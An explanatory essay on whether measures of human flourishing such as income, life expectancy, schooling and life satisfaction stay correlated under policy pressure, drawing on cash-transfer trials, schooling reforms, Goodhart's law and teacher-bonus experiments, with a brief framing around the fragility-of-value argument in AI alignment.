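# Do Measures of Human Flourishing Stay Correlated When Policy Pushes Hard on One of Them?

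## What the measures are and what it means for them to come apart

Human flourishing means how well people's lives go. Researchers track it with statistics such as income, life expectancy, schooling and people's ratings of their own lives, which tend to rise and fall together. People in richer countries usually live longer, are less likely to die in childhood and spend more years in school. Governments often try to improve one of these measures, for instance by paying hospitals for shorter waits or closing schools with poor exam results. Whether the other measures then keep up is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "keep up" means.

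The question also matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Nobody can write down everything people value, so developers train systems on a proxy, a measure pursued in place of something broader that people care about. A common proxy is the score from a reward model, a model trained to predict human judgements. The fragility of value argument holds that a powerful system that strongly optimised a slightly wrong or incomplete account of human values would produce an outcome with little value. Schools, health services and governments have long pursued incomplete measures, and their records give some evidence about what happens to the things those measures leave out.

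### The measures

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | The value of what a country produces in a year (gross domestic product, or GDP), divided by its population | Who gets the money, unpaid work, leisure, health |
| Life expectancy | The years a newborn would live if today's death rates at every age stayed the same | Pain, disability, and whether the years were good ones |
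| Child mortality | Deaths before the age of five for every 1,000 live births | Illness that does not kill, and everything after the fifth birthday |
| Years of schooling | Time spent in education | Whether anyone learned anything |
| Test scores | Correct answers on one exam | Subjects and abilities outside the exam |
| Life satisfaction | A person's own rating of life, usually from 0 to 10 | Hardships people have grown used to, and differences in how they use the scale |
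| Sense of meaning | Whether a person feels that life has a purpose | Comfort, safety and health |

Each measure misses something that another one captures, which is a reason to keep several, but even a long list is incomplete. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including their surroundings, and they concede that any survey will capture only some of those aspects.

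### How closely they move together

Correlation is the usual way to quantify how closely two measures move together. It ranges from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and −1 means that they lie on a falling one. A correlation of 0 means that there is no straight-line relation between them.

The best-known pair of measures is income and life expectancy. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per head and found a curve that climbs steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. The Preston curve has also shifted upward over time. A country today has a higher life expectancy than a country with the same real income had decades ago, because medical knowledge and public health have spread. In *Health, Income, and the Preston Curve*, Prados de la Escosura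 used data covering 150 years and found both the link between income and life expectancy and the upward shift.

Lumistats' *Correlation Explorer*, a charting tool that draws on World Bank data, gives a correlation of 0.57 between income and life expectancy across 209 countries in 2022. That probably understates the link, because the tool appears to use income in plain dollars, and a straight line fits a flattening curve badly. Demographers normally take the logarithm of income, so that every doubling counts the same. Ponthieres and Thibault's *Life Expectancy, Income and Long-Term Care* reports that the curve disappears among countries where dependency in old age is widespread.

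People with higher incomes also tend to rate their lives higher. Within a country, people with twice the household income rate their lives about 0.3 points higher on a scale of 0 to 10, according to the Economics Observatory, which draws on Gallup surveys in over 150 countries. Our World in Data's *Happiness and Life Satisfaction* reports that people in richer countries also tend to rate their lives higher, and that ratings have risen over time in most countries with sustained growth.

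Some of the link between national income and life ratings comes from other things that rich countries have. In *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) modelled national averages from 155 countries between 2005 and 2025. Six factors (income, healthy life expectancy, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption) accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in life ratings. With the other five held constant, each doubling of national income was associated with life ratings only about 0.2 points higher. Income did not predict how often people reported laughing, enjoying themselves or doing something interesting the day before.

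Another approach is to combine several measures into one and compare the result with GDP. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) does this with a welfare score that rises with consumption, leisure and length of life and falls with inequality. A country's score is the share of the average American's consumption that a person would need, living in American conditions, to be as well off as in that country. In a sample of 13 countries with detailed household data, the score had a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per head, but the median gap between a country's welfare and GDP figures was about 35 percent. France, for example, reached 92 percent of American welfare with a much lower income.

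Those two results are compatible because incomes differ so much between countries. The American Economic Association notes that Somalia's income per head in 2015 was about a hundredth of the American figure. With differences that large, a gap of 35 percent hardly affects the correlation, though it would matter a great deal to the people living in the country. The 0.98 correlation is also partly built in, since consumption is an ingredient of the welfare score and a large part of GDP. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* notes that the score depends on the assumptions of an economic model, but adds that the results held up when the two economists varied those assumptions.

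For the Global Flourishing Study, VanderWeele and colleagues surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries, mostly during 2023, and averaged twelve answers about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Indonesia had the highest average, 8.10 out of 10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89. The United States (7.11) and Sweden (7.10) were in the middle. Across the 22 countries, the average fell slightly as GDP per head rose, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

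Much of this turns on the wording of the question. Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, compared three questions within the same survey:

- The ladder question, which the World Happiness Report also uses, asks people to imagine a ladder with their best possible life at the top and to say which step they stand on. Its national averages had a correlation of 0.58 with GDP per head.
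- The satisfaction question asks how satisfied people are with life as a whole. Its correlation with GDP per head was 0.05.
- The happiness question asks how happy people usually feel. Its correlation was −0.08.

Lomas and colleagues suspect that the picture of a ladder makes people think of achievement and status. If so, a government could choose a measure of "wellbeing" that partly measures income.

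But with only 22 countries, the 95 percent confidence interval around that 0.05 runs from −0.38 to 0.46, so a moderate positive correlation is quite possible. The sample also contains no low-income country, and people may use a scale of 0 to 10 differently in different languages. By contrast, *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, finds a correlation of 0.75 between flourishing and the ladder, and ranks New Zealand, Ireland and Australia highest for flourishing.

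Measures of flourishing usually rise together, and meaning in life is the clearest exception. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used Gallup data from 132 countries. Gallup asked people, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*). Meaning was higher in poor countries, even though life satisfaction was substantially higher in rich ones. Religion explained part of the difference, even after Oishi and Diener controlled for education, fertility and individualism.

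The newer data show the same pattern. *Mapping Demographic Variations in Purpose and Meaning Across the World* ranks the 22 countries of the Global Flourishing Study, with Indonesia and Mexico first and second. Spain, Hong Kong, Germany, the United States, Australia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Japan are in the bottom nine. VanderWeele (2025), in *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study*, points out that Sweden is second on the ladder question and 19th on meaning. None of this proves that getting richer makes life less meaningful, and VanderWeele and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this.

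Within countries, people who are more satisfied with their lives also tend to find them more meaningful. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) calculated correlations among people living in the same country and averaged them over 22 countries. Life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.52 with meaning, 0.46 with health, 0.46 with close relationships and 0.34 with financial security. But *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a synthesis of earlier findings, reports a negative correlation between satisfaction and meaning at the level of nations, though Indonesia ranks first on both in the Global Flourishing Study. A correlation found among people therefore can't be assumed to hold among countries, or the reverse, and neither kind shows directly what happens to one country as it changes.

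### Three questions inside "stay correlated"

After incomes rise, asking whether health "stayed correlated" with income could mean at least three things: whether health still improved on average, whether it improved as much as the old relationship predicted, or whether richer places still have better health. The answers can differ, as in this example of four imaginary regions, with incomes in thousands of dollars and life expectancy in years.

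| Region | Income before | Life expectancy before | Income after | Life expectancy after: catch-up | Life expectancy after: decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 60 | 20 | 76 | 55 |
| East | 20 | 65 | 30 | 74 | 60 |
| South | 30 | 70 | 40 | 74 | 65 |
| West | 40 | 75 | 50 | 76 | 70 |

At the start, every extra $10,000 goes with five more years of life expectancy, and the correlation is 1. Every region then gains $10,000. In the catch-up case, life expectancy rises in every region to an average of 75 years, above the 72.5 expected from the old relationship. But the correlation drops to 0, because the poorest region gained the most years. In the decline case, life expectancy falls by five years in every region, but the correlation stays at 1.

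Any policy should be judged first by its effect on average income and health, because the correlation between them can fall while both improve, or hold steady while average health falls sharply. How places rank on the two measures matters for a narrower purpose, which is whether an official can tell which places are healthy by looking at income alone.

Something close to the decline case happened in the United States. *The U.S. Mortality Crisis as a Preston Curve Reversal* (Khanna, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares income and life expectancy across states from 1980 and across counties from 2000. The two measures rose together until 2010, but between 2010 and 2019 incomes kept rising while life expectancy stagnated or fell. The relationship between income and life expectancy across places still grew steeper, because richer states and counties held on to their gains better than poorer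 ones did.

Khanna and colleagues also examined a version of the second question. They used the relationships that held across counties in 2010 to predict life expectancy in 2019. Growth in income, wealth, college education and health insurance predicted longer lives than Americans actually had, while changes in poverty, inequality and marriage rates predicted shorter ones. The study is descriptive and doesn't identify a cause or test what happens when a government makes income a target, but it does show that the link between two measures can change within a decade.

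### Pressure, and two ways of coming apart

A measure becomes a target when someone attaches rewards, penalties or orders to it. Pressure is how hard they push, which depends on the stakes, how far the number must move from its usual range, and how many ways there are to move it. A teacher who gets a small bonus if her students' marks rise two points, on an exam that outsiders set and grade, is under mild pressure. An official who must double the harvest or lose his post, and who also writes the harvest report, is under heavy pressure.

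Most discussion of what happens when a measure is put under pressure draws on two remarks from the 1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a stable pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. He was writing about the link between two quantities, where officials hoped to use one to steer the other. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about social statistics, argued that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more open it is to corruption, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He thought school tests, for example, could be good indicators under normal teaching, but would indicate little and distort the teaching once scores became the goal.

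The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997. It is blunter than either original. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, and neither claimed that everything else people value must get worse. (Theorists have since split Goodhart's law into four formal kinds of failure.)

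Campbell's sentence combines two separate problems. The first is the reporting gap, the difference between a recorded number and the condition it is meant to measure. If a school tells its weakest pupils to stay at home on exam day, the average score rises even though nobody reads any better. The second is real divergence, where the targeted condition improves while another part of people's lives stalls or gets worse. For example, pupils might learn to read better because their school dropped sport and music to make room for reading, but end up less fit and less happy.

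Only real divergence is direct evidence about whether values themselves separate. The exam-day case shows that people will fake a number when faking is easy. Reading never improved in that case, so it can't show how much health or happiness a child loses when reading does improve. In the other case, the school gave up one good thing to get another, which is the kind of trade that would happen on a vast scale according to the fragility argument.

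A real gain made at the expense of something else can look identical in official records to a rise in the score alone, and a single policy can produce both. Researchers separate them with an audit measure, which is an independent measure of the same condition with no stakes attached, such as a second reading test that doesn't affect anyone's job. If pupils improve on both tests, the gain is probably real, and researchers can then ask what pupils lost in exchange. When scores rise only on the official exam, there may be no real gain to weigh against any losses.

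## Whether raising one measure causes the others to rise

If a policy raises people's actual incomes and not just the reported figures, whether their health also improves depends on why income and health were correlated in the first place. IZA World of Labor's *Do schooling reforms improve long-term health?* gives three possible explanations for the link between schooling and health: schooling may improve health, good health may help people get more schooling, or a third factor may affect both. These explanations fit other pairs of measures just as well.

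Family background is an obvious candidate for the third factor. Children of well-off parents tend to stay in school longer, eat better and live in safer places. A law that keeps poorer children in school for another year doesn't change their family background.

### How a shared cause inflates a correlation

Let X be the measure that a government pushes, Y another measure that people care about, and Z something that affects Y and tends to accompany X. A simple model is:

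Y = bX + cZ + noise

Here b is the direct effect, meaning how much Y changes when X rises by one unit and Z stays the same. The effect of Z is c, and the noise is everything else that affects Y, which the model assumes is unrelated to X. Anyone who plots Y against X and draws the best-fitting straight line, without taking Z into account, gets this slope:

observed slope = b + c · Cov(X,Z) / Var(X)

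The variance, Var(X), measures how widely X is spread, and the covariance, Cov(X,Z), measures how much X and Z vary together. The ratio Cov(X,Z)/Var(X) is the amount by which Z typically rises with each extra unit of X. The slope therefore includes both the effect of X itself and the effect of the Z that usually comes with it.

For example, let b be 0.2, c be 0.5 and the ratio be 0.8. The observed slope is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. If a policy raises X by one unit and leaves Z alone, Y rises by 0.2, a third of the 0.6 an official would expect from looking at the chart.

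Nobody in this example has cheated or sacrificed anything. Y still improves, and if b were zero it would stay the same. Y gets worse only if b is negative, or if the push uses up money, time or attention that Y depends on. The fragility of value argument predicts losses of that kind, so a smaller gain than expected is little evidence for it.

To measure b, researchers need changes in X that are unrelated to Z. The cleanest source of such changes is a lottery. If people receive extra income at random, the winners won't, on average, have better-educated parents than the losers. Where researchers can't run a lottery, they look for a natural experiment, in which a rule, date or accident exposes some people to a policy but not others who are otherwise similar.

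### Cash in rural Kenya

In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues studied a very large lottery of this kind. The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the economists had co-founded, gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. A household qualified if its home had a thatched roof. The money came in three payments over eight months, with no conditions, and equaled about 75 percent of such a household's annual spending.

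The economists randomly chose which of 653 villages got the money. Because cash can also affect neighbours, they randomly varied how many villages in an area received it, giving cash to two-thirds of the villages in some groups and one-third in others. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more than they otherwise would have, about the same gain as the recipients'. Local prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average, and each dollar of cash added about $2.50 to the local economy, so real incomes rose across the whole area.

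Infant deaths then fell by nearly half. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, collected the histories of more than 100,000 births through a 2023 census of the same villages and follow-up surveys of families who had moved away. Among eligible households in the villages with the least exposure to the cash, 40.2 babies per 1,000 died before their first birthday during the programme. In the villages with the most exposure, there were 17.9 fewer deaths per 1,000, a fall of 44 percent. A second method, which accounted for how much cash had reached nearby villages, put the fall at 48 percent.

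These figures rely on what families remembered six to eight years later, although people are unlikely to forget a baby's death. Walker and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two sets of villages in the years before the cash arrived. The money may have changed which women had babies, since the share of women giving birth temporarily rose by a tenth. But the largest fall in deaths came in the first nine months, among babies whose mothers were already pregnant when they learned they would be paid.

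There were 39.7 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births when families were receiving cash in the month of the birth, but essentially no reduction when the payments had ended before the pregnancy began. Infant mortality in the cash villages returned to the same level as in the other villages soon after the programme stopped.

Mothers seem to have used the money partly to rest. Women in the three months before or after giving birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, a drop of 53 percent. The share of births in hospital rose from 44 to 64 percent, even though the cash, unlike payments for giving birth in clinics, didn't depend on where a woman delivered. Deaths from causes around birth, such as preterm delivery, fell by 75 percent. But infant deaths also fell in areas far from any hospital, where hospital births hadn't risen significantly, so better access to care can't be the whole explanation.

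Walker and colleagues compared their result with the link between income and infant mortality across countries in 2014. That link predicts a 36 percent fall in infant deaths from an income gain of this size, and they found a fall of 44 to 48 percent. In this part of Kenya, the direct effect of money on infant survival was therefore about as large as the cross-country link predicts, so shared causes need not explain any of that link.

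The comparison is rough, because income differences between countries last for decades, while these households had a short burst of spending. The end of that burst may also explain why the benefit disappeared. Recipients were still spending 10 to 13 percent more three to seven years later, but on the cross-country slope a gain of that size goes with only about 7 to 9 percent fewer infant deaths, a change the study was too small to detect.

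However, infant deaths fell most in the households with the smallest predicted gains in consumption and assets a year and a half later, and hardly at all in those with the largest. Walker and colleagues suggest that families had to choose between investing the money in future earnings and spending it on the health of mother and baby. If so, a charity that chose the recipients likely to gain the most economically would have sent its money to families where it saved few lives. But the analysis was not planned in advance, and the poorest households also tended to have the smallest economic gains, so it is hard to separate the effect of this choice from the effect of poverty.

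### Cash in the United States

Two American trials gave people money for years and found much less. In the first, OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group, gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security, but they didn't last. People who received $1,000 a month used hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more. Their physical health did not improve, either in their own opinion or on clinical tests, and their mental health was no better after the first year. The payments also had no effect on the health of children in their households.

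Miller and colleagues could rule out even small improvements on many outcomes, so a small sample is not a good explanation for the trial's null results. In Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024), Sarah Miller advised governments that want better health to "start with the policies that are actually about health". Elizabeth Rhodes, OpenResearch's research director, pointed out that the money did give people the flexibility to meet their own needs and goals.

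The second trial, Baby's First Years, studied young children. In 2018 and 2019 researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line from maternity wards in four metropolitan areas and assigned each by lottery to receive either $333 or $20 a month. The larger payment raised a mother's income by about 20 percent on average, according to Results for America's *Baby's First Years* (2024).

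*Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth* (Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) found that, over the first three years, mothers who received more money bought more things for their children and spent more time on early learning activities with them.

When the children were four, however, the cash transfers had no statistically significant effect on their language, executive function (the ability to plan and control one's attention), social and emotional problems, or a measure of their brain activity. Three further outcomes, including early reading skills, showed no significant effect either. These results come from *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025), which had data on 891 of the children.

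CLASP (2025), an American anti-poverty group, objects that the $333 a month paid in Baby's First Years may be too little to make a measurable difference. The payment stayed the same however many children a family had, and it didn't rise with inflation. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why $1,000 a month didn't improve health in the OpenResearch trial, although that trial mostly measured adults.

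Other studies of income and young children have had mixed results. *Costs of child poverty*, a British government review, reports that 5 of 12 studies found that extra income improved children's cognitive development, and 2 of 8 found social and emotional benefits. These counts can hide a modest effect, because small studies often fail to detect one. An effect on children may also take longer than four years to appear. The latest analysis plan for Baby's First Years, *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026), covers follow-ups at ages six and eight.

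### Why cash may do more in poorer places

The usual explanation is diminishing returns. People spend the first extra dollars on food and medicine, and later ones on things that matter less to health. The flattening of the Preston curve fits this explanation, but the curve is a correlation, and shared causes could have given it that shape.

Better evidence comes from within the Kenyan trial. Every eligible household got the same sum, but nearly all of the reduction in infant deaths was among the poorer half. Both halves lived in the same region, with the same prices and hospitals, so differences between countries can't explain the contrast. This result fits diminishing returns well, though it again comes from an analysis that wasn't planned in advance.

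Diminishing returns may also help explain the gap between Kenya and the United States. On a logarithmic curve, where every doubling of income brings the same gain in health, a 20 percent rise in income, as in Baby's First Years, should improve health about a third as much as a 75 percent rise. A trial of 1,000 families might not detect an effect that small. But the OpenResearch payments were three times as large, and the findings were precise enough to rule out small effects on many outcomes. Either the curve is flatter than a logarithm among poor Americans, or something besides diminishing returns contributes to the gap.

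One difference is that infant deaths were far more common in Kenya, so there was more room for improvement. Edward Miguel, one of the economists in the Kenyan study, says in WBHM's *Researchers discover a secret weapon that saves babies’ lives* that infant and child mortality in rural Kenya is "an order of magnitude higher" than in the United States. Among 1,000 American babies, one would expect only a handful of deaths, so even a programme that halved infant mortality would prevent two or three. American researchers therefore measure other outcomes, such as blood test results and language skills, which may respond to money less, or more slowly. An adult's blood pressure reflects decades of living, so three years of extra income may not change it much.

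Timing may also explain some of the gap. The Kenyan cash worked mainly by helping women around the time of birth, and it did little for babies whose families were first paid several months later. The mothers in Baby's First Years joined after giving birth, so their money came too late to help them rest during pregnancy or have a safer delivery.

The Kenyan programme also made whole villages richer, and some of the fall in infant deaths came from cash given to neighbouring villages. The American trials gave money to scattered individuals, whose neighbours were no richer than before. Who gets the money matters in national statistics too, since oil income, for example, can raise a country's average income without reaching poor families.

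Diminishing returns probably explain part of the difference, but the trials differ in so many other ways that nobody can say how much. A fair test would give American and Kenyan families the same percentage increase at the same stage of pregnancy and measure the same outcomes.

### Whether longer lives raised incomes

The cash trials test whether income improves health, but better health could also raise a country's income, because healthy people can work and learn more. The best-known test of this idea uses the 1940s, when new drugs, insecticides and public health campaigns spread quickly around the world and cut deaths from infectious disease, including in very poor countries.

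Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, tried to isolate the part of the rise in life expectancy that was unrelated to a country's own economic progress. They combined each country's death rates from various diseases before new treatments existed with the dates when those treatments became available worldwide. This gave a predicted drop in mortality for each country, which was larger where more people had been dying of those diseases, regardless of how the economy was doing. The predicted drop was associated with large rises in life expectancy after 1940 but not before, as expected if the treatments caused the rises.

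Population grew more in countries where life expectancy rose more, by 1.7 to 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in life expectancy. Acemoglu and Johnson found that total GDP rose much less than population, even after 40 years. When population grows faster than GDP, income per head falls. They found no evidence that longer lives had raised income per head.

Bloom, Canning and Fink argue in *Disease and Development Revisited* that this conclusion assumes a country's initial health and income don't affect its later growth. The countries that gained most from the new treatments were those that had been sickest in 1940. If a sickly population slows growth for decades, these countries would have grown slowly anyway, and a simple comparison would make their health gains look like the cause. A later version, *Disease and Development Revisited* (2013), explains that such a lasting effect is likely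 because people who were often ill as children tend to be less productive as adults. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for starting conditions, the same data suggested that better health had raised incomes.

In their 2014 reply, Acemoglu and Johnson controlled for earlier health with life expectancy data going back to 1900, and also used estimates of how health affects individual workers. They still found no positive effect on income per head.

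The disagreement is hard to settle because the sickest countries had the most room to improve, so economists can barely separate the effects of starting health from those of later health gains. The answer also depends on how they model the delay before health affects income. The evidence is weak both for a large boost to income and for the claim that longer lives made countries poorer.

If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, health and income did diverge, since health really improved while income per head stalled. The divergence is mild, though, because an average can stall partly when people who would have died are alive to be counted in it, and their survival is not a loss. Jones and Klenow's welfare score rises with length of life, so it would clearly rise here even if consumption stayed the same.

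### Whether extra schooling lengthened lives

The link between schooling and health looks unusually strong. In the United States in 2006, 25.6 percent of adults with 11 years of education said their health was fair or poor, compared with 14.4 percent of those whose education ended with high school graduation. *The Effect of Education on Adult Health and Mortality* (Clark and Royer, 2010) cites these figures and notes that the British government had mentioned better health as a reason for raising the school leaving age to 18.

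They tested the idea with two earlier British laws. The first raised the minimum school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, for anyone born on or after 1 April 1933. The second raised it to 16 in 1972, for anyone born on or after 1 September 1957. Children born just before one of these dates could leave school a year earlier than those born just after it, but they had otherwise grown up in the same conditions. Any sudden jump in health at the cut-off should therefore come from the extra schooling.

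The first law kept about half of the affected children in school for an extra year, and the second kept about a quarter. Men affected by the 1947 law went on to earn more, which suggests they had learned something useful.

But they didn't live longer. Clark and Royer used records of deaths in England and Wales from 1970 to 2007. About 18.4 percent of the people born around the 1933 cut-off died between the ages of 45 and 69, and the data rule out a reduction of more than 0.08 percentage points. The 1972 law had little or no effect on deaths between 20 and 44 either, though this result is much less precise. About 2.4 percent of people died at those ages, and the data are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.34 points, or a seventh of those deaths.

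In survey answers, the correlation between schooling and health can greatly overstate the effect of schooling. Among people born near the 1933 cut-off who had left school by 16, each extra year of education was associated with a chance of reporting fair or worse health that was nine percentage points lower. The 1947 law lowered that chance by only about 0.8 points across everyone it covered. Roughly half of them stayed in school longer because of the law, so the estimated effect is less than two points per extra year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is precise enough to reject the nine-point figure. In the terms of the formula, most of the observed slope came from other differences between people who stay in school and people who leave.

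Two studies with similar designs reached the same conclusion. Clark and Cummins (a different Clark) studied three extensions of compulsory schooling in England and found that none lengthened lives. A 1947 reform in Japan added up to three years of compulsory schooling and abolished secondary school fees, which should have helped poor children most. Yet *Education and Later-life Mortality* reports no improvement in death rates up to age 87.

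A more encouraging result came from the economist Adriana Lleras-Muney, who in 2005 used American state schooling laws from the early twentieth century to estimate that a year of schooling cut the chance of dying over the next decade by more than 30 percent. Dorsett, Lui and Weale (2014), in *Education and its Effects on Income and Mortality of Men*, give her estimate as up to 1.7 extra years of life at age 35. But schooling was already rising and mortality already falling in the generations she studied, and Clark and Royer cite later work showing that the estimate depends heavily on how one adjusts for those trends. The laws also affected only about 5 percent of children, so a small error in the trends could easily exceed the laws' effect.

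*Education causally affects health and mortality*, by Fischer, Karlsson and colleagues, is a broader test from Sweden. It combines seven education reforms from 1936 to 1968 with comparisons between twins and between siblings. On average, each extra year of schooling prevented 6.4 of the usual 89 early deaths per 1,000 people. This effect is well below what the ordinary correlation between schooling and early death implies, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only their most credible comparisons.

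The benefit was also concentrated in men. Among Swedish women, more education was not reliably associated with fewer early deaths overall, and it was associated with more deaths from cancer. Fischer and colleagues suggest that changes in marriage, childbearing and contraception may be involved. In *Compulsory schooling reforms, education and mortality in twentieth century Europe*, Gathmann, Jürges and Reinhold studied 18 reforms and likewise found small reductions in mortality for men but apparently none for women.

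In the Swedish data, laws that required more schooling had a larger estimated effect on early deaths than reforms that opened new schools or a new university. Although the estimates are imprecise, this is evidence against the idea that compulsory schooling has less effect because teenagers who are made to stay in school may not get much out of it.

Davies, Dickson and colleagues (2023) reported conflicting findings on the 1972 British law in *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income*, which used data from the UK Biobank, a large database of volunteers. They also used a second method, based on the fact that people inherit genetic variants associated with education partly by chance. The results from both methods mostly suggested that education improves later health, lowering rates of diabetes and the risk of death. They also suggested that education leads people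 to drink more alcohol and do less moderate exercise.

For mortality, Clark and Royer's evidence is stronger. They had death records for the whole population, whereas only 5.5 percent of the people the Biobank invited took part, and they were unusually well educated. Davies and colleagues gave extra weight to underrepresented groups, but that can't correct for every difference between volunteers and other people. The genetic method also has a weakness, because a variant linked to education may affect health by some other route.

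A newer American study, *Education and Mortality* (Domnisoru, Malinovskaya and Taylor, 2025), linked the records of people who were children in 1940 to their later deaths. It found that the better educated lived longer, even after detailed adjustments for parents, household and neighbourhood. But these adjustments remove only the shared causes that a census records. They can't remove differences in patience or childhood health, for example, which may affect both how long people stay in school and how long they live.

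Together, the reforms suggest that an extra year of school lengthens men's lives slightly in some countries and has almost no effect in others. Raising the school leaving age in Britain increased schooling and, at least for men, wages. It improved health far less than the correlation between schooling and health suggested, but there is no good evidence that it made health worse.

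## How attention shifts to what is tested

Pressure on test scores could do more harm than a higher school leaving age, because a school day has a fixed number of hours. A teacher who spends another hour preparing her class for the maths exam has to take that hour from something else. If she takes it from science lessons, her pupils may learn less science, but if she takes it from her own breaks, they lose nothing.

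### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard economic model of this choice. One of their examples was an American dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought the money would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the exam. In the model, either side can be right, depending on whether work on one task makes work on the other harder or easier.

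In a simplified version, a teacher divides her effort between tested skills, T, and untested skills, U. Her employer can measure only T, and pays her a reward of a for each unit of it. She also gets some satisfaction, m, from each unit of either kind of teaching, so she does some of both even without a bonus. Effort is tiring, and each extra unit is more tiring than the last. She chooses T and U to make this total as large as possible:

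aT + m(T + U) − ½T² − ½U² − kTU

The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two tasks affect each other. It is positive if they compete, so that work on one makes work on the other more tiring. It is negative if they help each other, as when a class that reads well is easier to teach other subjects.

The teacher adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings her. That gives two conditions:

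T + kU = m + a

U + kT = m

Solving them shows that when the reward rises by 1, T rises by 1/(1 − k²) and U changes by −k/(1 − k²). Tested effort always rises, while untested effort falls if k is positive and rises if k is negative. Here is one example with a positive k and one with a negative k, with m chosen so that the teacher starts with 10 units of effort on each task.

| Case | Reward | Tested effort | Untested effort | Total |
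|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (k = 0.5, m = 15) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Tasks compete (k = 0.5, m = 15) | 3 | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Tasks help each other (k = −0.5, m = 5) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Tasks help each other (k = −0.5, m = 5) | 3 | 14 | 12 | 26 |

Tested effort rises from 10 to 14 in both cases, so an employer who looked only at the test scores couldn't tell whether the untested skills had gained or lost.

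Even when the tasks compete, the reward may be worth paying because the teacher works harder in total. Her pupils get four more units of tested teaching and two fewer of untested teaching. They benefit overall if a unit of untested teaching is worth less than twice as much as a unit of tested teaching.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best reward for the employer to offer. If scores measured tested effort perfectly, the best reward would be the value of a unit of tested teaching minus k times the value of a unit of untested teaching. With values of 4 and 2, that is 3 when the tasks compete and 5 when they help each other. If the untested teaching were worth 8, the best reward in the competing case would be zero, even though the tested skills are worth having. Luck in the scores lowers the best reward because it makes the teacher's pay risky.

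In an extreme case of the model, the teacher cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it. Any reward for tested skills, however small, then leads her to put all her effort into them. If the untested work is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, since he could earn it by taking less care. They also suggest dividing the work, so that one teacher covers basic skills and another covers higher-level thinking.

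### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

The model doesn't determine whether k is positive or negative in real schools. Two randomised trials of teacher bonuses give some conflicting evidence. Both measure gains in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the usual spread of scores around their average, and a gain of 0.1 would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to above about 54 percent of pupils.

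In western Kenya, the Dutch charity International Child Support offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools, chosen by lottery from 100 struggling ones. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary. They went to all the upper-grade teachers in schools whose pupils had the highest or most improved average on the government's district exams. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away from the exams, the prize formula gave a very low score to anyone who was absent.

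Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) compared the two groups of schools. In the second year of the programme, they found these differences:

- On the prize formula, the schools with prizes were 0.22 standard deviations ahead.
- Among pupils who sat the government exam, they were 0.14 ahead, which was only weakly significant.
- On a separate exam that had no effect on the prizes, there was essentially no difference.

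About two-thirds of the gain on the formula came from more pupils sitting the exam. The formula counted an absent pupil as roughly 13 points out of 100, while pupils who sat the exam scored 38 on average, so getting more pupils to sit it was an easy way to raise a school's average. The dropout rate didn't fall, which means the extra candidates were already enrolled.

Teachers in the prize schools held more exam preparation sessions, but they were absent as often as before, on about a fifth of school days, and set no more homework. Three-quarters of them told the researchers they set more, but their pupils' answers showed no difference. Pupils in these schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions where they had to write in the answer. Their lead on the formula used to award the prizes disappeared once the prizes stopped.

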